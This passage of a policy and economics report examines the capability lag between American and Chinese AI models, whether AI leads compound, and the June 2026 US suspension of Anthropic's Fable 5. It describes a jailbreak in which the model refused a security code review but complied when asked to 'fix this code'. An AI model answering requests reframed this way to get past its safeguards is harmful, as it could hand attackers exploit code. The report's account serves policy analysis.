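All these figures measure how long ago the frontier had the capability that the follower has now. The lag is longer when measured as the time the follower will take to match today's frontier. Anthropic gave selected customers access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match it about nine to 11 months later if trends held. On Moonshot's own trend, its models would match it in late December 2026, but its next flagship may not arrive until the middle of 2027.

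Sources agree less on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's cyber figure was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since fallen. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others then work out how it did so. It reports that the time open models need to match the first model of each era has halved each time, most recently from 8.5 months for reasoning models to between 4.8 and six months for models that work as agents. But the latest drop is roughly half only at the lower end of that range, and about 30% at the upper end. Three eras are also very few for a trend, and the firm's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work even though K3 scores higher on their tests.

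On Epoch's index, the lag looks steadier. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, but a percentage doesn't show how many months separate two models. A roughly constant lag of four to eight months fits the evidence better than a collapsing or widening lag.

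### Why a steady lag can mean a steady ratio

Compute and efficiency combine into what researchers call effective compute: the amount of computing a developer uses, multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader has

g^(L/12)

times as much as the follower. Assume that *g* is 10. A four-month lag then means a factor of about 2.2, a seven-month lag 3.8, and a 12-month lag 10. These ratios stay the same for as long as the lag and the growth rate do.

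The absolute gap in effective compute grows even when the follower stays four months behind. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a leader with 100 units and a follower with 46 will have 1,000 and 464 a year later. The gap in units grows tenfold, but the gap in index points barely changes because index scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute.

This also helps to explain how Chinese developers manage with so little compute. If they have a tenth of the compute but are only a factor of 2.2 behind in effective compute, they must be making up a factor of about 4.6 elsewhere. That is close to the several-fold saving that Epoch AI attributes to distillation. Distillation should not get all the credit, though, because Chinese companies have had fewer customers to serve and could put more of their chips into training. If the lag were seven months, only a factor of 2.6 would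 be left to explain.

To stay the same number of months behind, a follower must increase its effective compute as fast as the leader does. If the follower's effective compute grew only fivefold in a year while the leader's grew tenfold, a four-month lag would grow to about 7.6 months.

### What could change the lag

Chinese chips could eventually supply that growth, but probably not soon. Huawei produces only a few per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia, and its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's estimate. If the race depended only on those two sites and both countries used equally good methods, China would be about 14 months behind at the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer run,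 when Chinese chip production could catch up.

Chinese developers have relied on foreign data centres to cover the shortage. Nvidia chips rented abroad were reportedly crucial to Kimi K3 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all foreign compute. It has rented more capacity in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips.

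Longer intervals between launches increase the average lag because a model falls further behind the frontier after its launch. Suppose a developer launches a model that is five months behind and replaces it six months later. By then the old model is 11 months behind, and the average over the cycle is eight. With a 12-month interval, the average is 11. Launches by other Chinese companies partly fill these intervals, unless the same shortage delays them too.

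American companies can also hold models back. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, but the public didn't get a model of similar strength, Fable 5, until June. During such a delay, followers can't distil the model because they can't query it, and comparisons between public models don't show the leader's true position. Such delays aren't new. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days from the end of GPT-4's training to its release, and perhaps 114 days from the end of Mythos's training to the launch of Fable 5.

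Money may also become a limit for followers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which leaves them less income to spend on the next model. A leader with better models may use them to speed up its own research, which would widen the lag even if the compute ratio stayed fixed.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

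A follower that stays behind the frontier can still reach any given level of capability quickly, because each level gets cheaper to build and use. In the table, training compute comes from Epoch AI's records and the cost of use from AISI's cyber tests. Training compute is in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run.

| Earlier model | Later model of similar strength | Time between releases | Change |
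|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Google's Gemma 2 27B | 12 months | Training compute fell from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | under 6 months | Training compute fell from 6.6 × 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Cost per task fell from $15.17 to $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | Cost per task fell from $12.50 to $0.28 |

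The training figures suggest a roughly tenfold fall in a year or less, but they probably overstate the pace. Counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, gives a fall of about 3.5 times a year. GPT-5's compute is a speculative estimate, and K2.5 scored about two points lower. The figures also exclude the cost of experiments and of the stronger models whose answers a follower may have used. AISI calculated the costs of use from advertised prices, for tasks that both models solved every time.

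Even at the slower rate of 3.5 times a year, today's frontier run would need only about a twelfth as much compute in two years and a fortieth in three. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. More countries will therefore be able to build or run a given model, and a cap on training compute meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to fall at a similar pace.

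### What open weights give everyone else

China's record is weak evidence about whether Brazil or Britain could do the same. Mistral, a French company, is probably the strongest AI developer outside the two producer states, and its models have been further behind than China's. Its Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 134 on Epoch's index, a score OpenAI had reached eight months before. The version of Mistral's Large 2 released in November 2024 was about six months behind. Mistral evidently lacked something besides chips, because Large 2 took roughly six times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out a month after the November version and scored nearly four points higher.

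For most countries, the practical benefit of open weights is that they can use a model without the risk that a supplier will switch it off. AISI warns that the developer also loses control, and cannot restore safeguards once users have removed them. Running a large model takes far less hardware than training one. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s, although serving many people at once would take more. A frontier training cluster has over 100,000 chips.

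The downloaded file doesn't include the training data, the failed experiments or the people who ran them. A team in São Paulo that adapts K3 is in the same position as the Latam-GPT team with Llama, and has to wait for Moonshot to publish the next model. It can distil K3 into a smaller model without the risk that Moonshot will cut it off, which is an advantage over distilling Claude. But the copy will usually be weaker than K3, so the team's lag behind K3 adds to China's lag behind the frontier.

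Developers may not release the next open model, since they have changed their minds about openness several times. Meta's chief executive championed open models in 2024, then the company moved towards closed ones and later promised open versions "eventually". Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba seemed to be closing its best models in early 2026, but in July it announced that its largest would be open-weight. Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in the same month. Interconnects attributes most Chinese companies' openness to a practical need for users and attention. Companies that now have plenty of paying customers need the attention less, so their interests could soon conflict with Xi's policy. If they closed their models, China's own lag would hardly change, but other followers would fall further behind the frontier.

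### AI and the East Asian conditions

Seven of the conditions behind South Korea's and Taiwan's success can be checked against this evidence. The other two, a government that stops supporting failing firms and no powerful lobby for imports, vary too much from country to country for a single answer.

| Condition | China | Most other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Technology for sale | Partly; American developers sell access but try to stop distillation | Yes, through open weights |
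| Tools for sale | Only within American limits, apart from smuggling | Mostly, with long waits and new licence rules in some countries |
| A shrinking lag | Unclear; steady on the general index, shorter in some tests | No sign of it in France's scores up to mid-2025 |
| Money for years of losses | Yes so far, with far less capital than American rivals | Rarely at frontier scale |
| Engineers who return | Most who go to American institutions stay | Many leave |
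| Foreign customers | Growing, but revenue is still small | Few |
| Permission from the leading power | No | Yes for now, with conditions |

China lacks several things that Samsung had, most importantly access to the best tools, but its developers have stayed close to the frontier through skill, rented chips and other people's models. Most other countries can get the technology but have no company in a position to learn from it as Samsung did.

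Continuing to advance after catching up would also be harder than it was in memory chips. When Samsung caught its rivals, it could keep buying the same machines they used. A Chinese developer that matched the best American models would have no stronger model left to distil and would have to rely on its own inventions and compute. Interconnects takes a more hopeful view, because a distilled model can sometimes outperform its teacher and Chinese developers may be more efficient. But beating a teacher on some tests is much easier than overtaking a leader with ten times the compute.

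## Whether a lead in AI compounds

The followers' lag of four to eight months will stay steady only if they improve as fast as the leaders. A lead compounds when being ahead makes a developer or country improve faster, so that the gap grows even if nobody holds the followers back. This could happen if better models speed up the AI research that produces the next ones, or if the best models earn the revenue to buy the most compute. Automation could also widen the gap between countries by replacing the cheap labour that poorer countries' growth has depended on.

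### AI that speeds up AI research

Many people who work on AI expect the research loop to outweigh other factors. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises their view that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that progress will then speed up dramatically.

Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of research effort eventually yields *r* doublings in the efficiency of AI methods. If AI does all the research, more efficient methods amount to more research effort, so one extra doubling of compute leads to *r* doublings of efficiency, then *r*² more, and so on. For *r* below one, these add up to

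r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

With *r* at 0.7, the total is about 2.3 doublings, or a fivefold gain. A leader that starts one doubling ahead in compute ends up 3.3 doublings ahead in effective compute, and the gap then stops growing. If *r* is one or more, the sum has no limit and a small head start keeps growing. Estimates of *r* are very uncertain.

People will still do some of the research for a while, which limits how much AI can speed it up. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times faster. Waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips limits the speedup in the same way.

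Faster research could enlarge a lead even if the lag in months stayed the same. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year for everyone instead of tenfold, the leader would have almost 15 times the effective compute of a developer seven months behind, instead of 3.8 times. The lag would also grow if the leader kept its best models for its own research.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the self-improvement loop seriously but doubt that it has begun in earnest. They argue that AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose success is easy to check, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is growing. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace a researcher who has to choose the question, but weaker evidence about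 the loop, because much of the work in an AI company has a measurable target, such as training a model to the same score with fewer chips. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the view that AI will spread like earlier technologies "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

### Revenue that buys compute

The revenue loop, in which revenue pays for computing power that helps bring in more revenue, is already running. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its spending on compute was then expected to double in one quarter, to about $6 billion, and it agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another. OpenAI's computing power has grown about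 fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025.

The loop has a limit because companies can't indefinitely increase their compute faster than the world's total grows. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They could then grow only as fast as the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even allowing for better chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, and three more doublings would take it to nearly 8% of today's output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

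Investors could stop the loop sooner. In *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, lists the sustainability of AI investment among the main risks to the world economy. The cloud companies leading the construction already spend most of their operating profits on it.

Physical bottlenecks may matter more than money. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the yearly growth factor of AI compute will fall from 3.4 in the past to 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only so many lithography machines. It still projects that total capacity will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031.

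Most of the evidence for the revenue loop concerns companies. When Anthropic rents xAI's chips, compute moves from one American company to another and the American share stays the same. The Europe 2031 forecast puts the United States at a little under 70% of world compute capacity in 2031, China at 15%, Europe at 5% and everyone else at 11%, which is close to today's division. The forecast counts gigawatts, which overstates China's share of computing power because its chips do less work per unit of electricity. So two companies could come to dominate the industry while the ratio between countries' capacity barely changed.

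### Automation and cheap labour

South Korea and Taiwan began their development by exporting goods made by low-wage workers. If machines make such goods more cheaply, poor countries lose export income. They then have less to spend on electricity, schools and computers, so they adopt AI more slowly and fall further behind.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, worked out when a whole country would lose. In their model, a poor country has only labour to sell, and rich countries combine that labour with capital:

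Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is world output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The poor country earns (1 − α)Y/L per worker. An invention that lets capital do more of the work raises α, so labour gets a smaller share of a larger total. The table shows the effect of α rising from 0.40 to 0.50.

| Capital per worker in the world | Change in world output | Change in the poor country's income |
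|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7% | −11% |
| 10 | +26% | +5% |

(The units of capital are arbitrary. Companies adopt the invention whenever the figure is above one.)

A small increase in α, capital's share of income, makes a country that owns no capital poorer if world capital per worker is below e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.40. A country that owns some capital may avoid this loss. At the same α, if world capital per worker is 2, countries lose if their own capital per worker is less than about 46% of the world average. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to be among the winners.

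Their model revives part of Prebisch's argument about the terms of trade. Cheaper AI does little to help a garment worker, who mostly needs food and fuel. If machines push down the price of garments, an hour's labour buys less of both. Resource exporters face a similar risk if AI helps industry use less oil or metal.

Workers' loss may be temporary. When capital becomes more productive, people tend to build more of it, which raises wages, and in the simplest version of the model workers end up better off. They can still lose permanently if skilled workers or the owners of land and minerals take the gains. The model doesn't predict how long a temporary loss would last, and one lasting 30 years could ruin a development plan.

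A model from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adds another way for the gap to widen. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, divided the world into a rich and a poor region, with income per person 15 times higher in the rich one. "Robots" stand for all technology that replaces workers, including AI software. Companies use more of them where wages are high:

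(robots per worker, rich ÷ poor) = (wage, rich ÷ poor)^σ

The exponent σ measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages in the rich region are ten times those in the poor region, the rich region has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. Data on industrial robots in 43 countries suggest that σ is between 1.5 and 3, but this is only a rough guide.

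Alonso and colleagues then doubled the productivity of robots in both regions at once. With σ at 3, the rich region's output eventually rose by 39%, and the poor region's by much less. The poor region's output fell for a while because its savers sent their money to the rich region, where robots earned more. Closing the border to capital prevented most of that fall, but it also took away the poor region's chance to own some of the robots. When robots could replace only unskilled workers, the rich region's gain shrank to about 23%. In a version with two kinds of goods, the poor region could lose permanently because its exports became cheaper, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model.

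Both regions in this model get the better robots at the same time, so the gap widens even without export controls or a monopoly. But the model holds the rest of the productivity difference between the regions fixed, which excludes the kind of learning that made Samsung a leader. It therefore leaves open whether learning would outweigh the effect of robots.

So far the cheap-labour loop is mostly theory. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), by the chief economist for Asia and the Pacific at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where workers could lose jobs to AI and the government lacks the money to retrain them. Its best evidence of actual job losses is a fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI in the United States, but evidence from call centres in Manila would test the loop better.

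### How much divergence the newer models find

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a later IMF paper, models AI's effects over the next decade based on how many jobs AI can affect, how ready a country is to use it, and whether the country can get the chips, data and services. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Exposure brings a risk of job losses, but in this model it is also the source of the gains from AI.

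Over ten years, AI raises world output by between 1.3% and almost 4%, and American output by between 1.9% and 5.6%, compared with a world without AI. Advanced economies gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access to AI, the American gain is more than three times theirs. Better preparation narrows the difference but doesn't remove it.

The amounts behind these ratios are small. Suppose the United States gains 5.6% over the decade and a low-income country gains a third of that. The poorer country's income would fall by about 3.5% relative to America's. It could make up the loss by growing one percentage point faster for less than four years.

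Cerutti and colleagues treat the productivity gains from AI as an input, so AI in their model does not speed up research or fund the next generation of AI. The model measures how unevenly the benefits of a given improvement are distributed, but it cannot show whether a lead compounds. It also leaves out unemployment and the difficulty of reorganising companies around AI.

Other economists also expect richer countries to gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper covering 56 economies and 16 industries, finds that advanced economies gain more in the short run because they have more knowledge-based industries and are better prepared. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests that poorer countries with few such industries risk gaining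 less. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, April 2026) collects lessons from a scenario-planning workshop.

The forecasts in the UNDP's December 2025 report, *The Next Great Divergence*, are mixed. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, but warns that without deliberate policy the gains will go mainly to countries that already have the skills, electricity and computers. Schellekens comes closest to describing dependency in the full sense when he warns about governments that rely on foreign systems they cannot inspect.

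### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The most extreme version of compounding has one country's economy growing until everyone else's is negligible. If a country starts with a share *s* of world output and grows at rate *g* while the rest grow at rate *h*, it passes 50% after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h))

years. The table starts from a share of 25%, roughly the American share at market exchange rates.

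| Leader's yearly growth | Everyone else's | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 10% | 8% | 60 | 180 |
| 30% | 25% | 28 | 84 |

The leader's growth rate is speculative in every row. South Korea and Taiwan grew at close to 10% for decades, but they were adopting technology that others had invented. No country at the technological frontier has grown that fast, and no large economy has sustained 30%. Holding everyone else at 3% is just as speculative, since they would probably use the same technology. The starting share also depends on the measure. Adjusted for price differences, it is about 15%, which lengthens the 17 years to 26. In the IMF's high estimate, AI adds about half a percentage point a year to American growth. At that pace, the United States would take about two centuries to reach half of world output, even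 if nobody else gained anything from AI.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that calls its own conclusions tentative, goes further than steady growth. Today an economy cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could build more of them, and growth would itself speed up as the economy expanded. Forethought represents this with

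Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so bigger economies grow faster. The table applies this to a leader with 60% of world output that starts at 5% a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 5% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 10% |
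| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 50% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so it must fail before then. But it only needs to hold long enough for the leader to pull away.

A country with 25% of world output would not outgrow the rest of the world, because the other 75% could trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc. Forethought therefore puts the threshold at half of world output. It thinks the United States could reach about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States already has about 25%, so its share cannot rise eightfold. The analogy works only if the ratio of its output to everyone else's does, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give it about 73% of the total. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

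No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading might see its output fall at first to a third of its previous level. Forethought thinks the leader might accept this if growth were fast enough to recover the loss within a few years. Members of a bloc might be more hesitant, because once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, a majority within it could stop trading with the minority and outgrow them too.

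Forethought finds the objection about copying most convincing. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Workers in a German factory might use an American model to learn to build better robots, but those robots would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. That would mean blocking sales the leader's own companies want to make.

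A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. That might protect a training method, but it would not protect a robot or a chip that a customer can take apart.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns. A Forethought essay gives the example of solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. This scenario adds another speculative step to an argument that already has several, and the essay sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

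### Slow adoption and trade

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of change. AI may find new drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials still take years. If the leading country's hospitals and ministries take ten years to adopt a new model, other countries have most of that time to obtain a similar one. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

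Slow adoption helps followers only if they adopt about as fast as the leader. By the end of 2025, AI had 1.2 billion users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. But those countries have about five sixths of the world's people, so roughly one person in eight there was using AI, compared with more than one in four in rich countries. In some high-income countries two people in three use it, while in many low-income countries close to 5% do. Among countries with good electricity and internet access, how widely people use AI doesn't closely match how advanced the country's own AI is. Use is much higher in Singapore than in the United States, for example.

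Counting users may also miss the more important gap, which is in how intensively countries use AI. A student in Lagos who asks a chatbot for help with homework and an American bank that runs thousands of AI agents could each count as one user. Schellekens cites work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on how technologies spread over two centuries. New inventions reached poor countries sooner and sooner, but the difference in how intensively rich and poor countries used them grew.

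Trade spreads the gains more reliably. If several developers sell similar models, competition pushes prices down and customers keep much of the benefit, as a German factory would in Forethought's example. The World Trade Organization projects that AI could expand trade by nearly 40% by 2040, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025), but it expects countries without good digital infrastructure and skills to get less of the growth. Trade can also spread the losses that Korinek and Stiglitz describe, so a country's position depends heavily on what it sells.

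The evidence for uneven gains from AI is much stronger than the evidence for a runaway lead. Poor countries will probably benefit less from AI than rich ones for at least a decade. A runaway lead requires advances in AI to speed up further AI research and technology to stop spreading, and neither has clearly happened.

### What to watch

The following observations, over the next three to five years, would help to decide between the two views.

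| Measure | Would favour compounding | Would favour spreading gains |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended AI research | Reviewers accept agents' papers, and efficiency gains speed up with the same number of chips | Agents still need people to choose questions and judge results |
| Lag between American and Chinese models | Rises well above 14 months | Stays near seven months or falls |
| American share of AI compute | Climbs well above 70% | Stays level or falls |
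| AI investment | Doubles yearly, paid for by revenue | Levels off as chips, power or money run short |
| Exports from cheap-labour industries | Prices and orders fall in countries such as Viet Nam and the Philippines | Earnings hold up, or workers move into better-paid exports |
| AI use at work in low-income countries | Stays rare while use deepens in rich countries | Rises quickly, with measurable gains in output |
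| Economic growth | The leader stays above 5% a year while others do not | Growth rises in many countries at once, or in none |

The measured lag would understate a leading company's lead if the company kept its best models for its own research. Outsiders could account for those models only if the company reported them or let inspectors in.

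## Whether producers can cut others off, and what dependent states can withhold

A country that cannot build frontier AI can still rent it, so long as the seller and its government allow it. In June 2026 the American government stopped the sale of two models overnight. What it could gain by threatening to do so again depends on how well the countries that buy American AI could manage without it, and on what they could refuse to sell in return.

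### How trade turns into power

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had left Nazi Germany, explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how a large state gains power over a small one by trading with it. His main case was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe before the war. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Bulgaria could not have found other buyers quickly, while Germany would hardly have noticed the loss. (The Herfindahl-Hirschman index carries his name because he introduced the measure in 1945, as Akimitsu notes.)

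In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks. International payments, for example, rely on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other instructions. A state with legal authority over such a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a University of Surrey study, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI now works the same way, with a few companies' products and the cloud services that run them as the hub.

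The strength of a threat to cut off supplies therefore depends on how much the dependent state would still lose after turning to substitutes. The threat is credible only if the producer can bear its own losses from carrying it out.

Suppose a foreign model is worth $10 million a month to a country's hospitals. An open-weight model would recover 70% of that value but would take three months to install. The table shows the hospitals' loss from a cutoff, in millions of dollars.

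| Length of the cut-off | No substitute | Substitute installed after the cut-off | Substitute already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| One year | 120 | 57 | 36 |

In a short cut-off, a substitute is useless unless somebody has already installed it. In a long one, its quality matters more.

### From chips to running models

The United States tried to control software in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Programmers published the methods and code anyway, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on digital goods have generally done far worse than controls on physical ones.

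AI controls therefore began with hardware. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and it later extended the restrictions to countries that might pass them on. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, and expresses doubt that chips will remain a chokepoint permanently.

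In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule extending the controls to the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to chips, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced a cap. Allies in the middle tier objected. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

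Encryption is a good guide to what would happen if a government tried to recall an open-weight model. The comparison works poorly for closed models, because customers never receive a copy and the developer can cut off their access.

### The June 2026 cut-off

At the start of June, Anthropic was widening foreign access to Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. It had given the model to about 50 organisations in April so that they could find flaws in their own software, and it now announced that it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries. The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those countries. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was also due to get access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

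On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days early. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

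The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found in Fable 5. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. According to an article from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Fable refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that officials had given it 90 minutes and no technical details.

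Anthropic's later tests support its position on the technical question. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable had written code to exploit only one of the flaws, and that every other model the company tried could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, foreign attackers could get elsewhere anything the order denied them. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, although government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

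On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the restrictions on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained or gained access, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model, to only about 20 partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner by name. The government later dropped this restriction too.

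The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms given in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its foreign partners.

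### What the episode proved

The American government can cut off worldwide access to a frontier model within a few hours, even for allies. Customers who used Anthropic's models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access, because the government's order bound Anthropic wherever its models ran.

The legal basis for cutting off access is weaker than the practical one. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. Officials had already used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but Rozenshtein (2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) called this the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He found the legal framework plausible at first sight, but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American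 servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to such use.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The department had cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet its order covered every foreign national. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to a technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights. The department could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, but the regulations exempt finished software from the release rule even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

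At least one customer sued on 23 June, but lawsuits offer little protection to a foreign hospital, because Anthropic complied within hours and courts take months.

**Denial and coercion.** The United States did not ask any foreign government for anything when it issued the June order. The France-based law professor Théodore Christakis therefore argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, though he allows that it may have been a mistaken or excessive response to a security problem. He is right about June, but Washington could use the same means to extract concessions. Governments that have seen access cut off for security reasons have to allow for it being cut off to coerce them too.

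**The customers' loss.** The suspension was a mild test because Fable 5 was only three days old and users could go back to Anthropic's previous best model or switch to a competitor. They lost only the difference in quality, though Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses stopped in the middle of a task. One likely reason is that some companies' software switches to the newest model automatically, a risk Greenberg Traurig told its clients to check for in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Nobody knows how much customers would lose in a year without any American model.

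**The producer's loss.** The order affected Americans as much as foreigners because Anthropic could not tell them apart. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown would worry investors. A second CEPA article claims that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, but it gives no sales figures.

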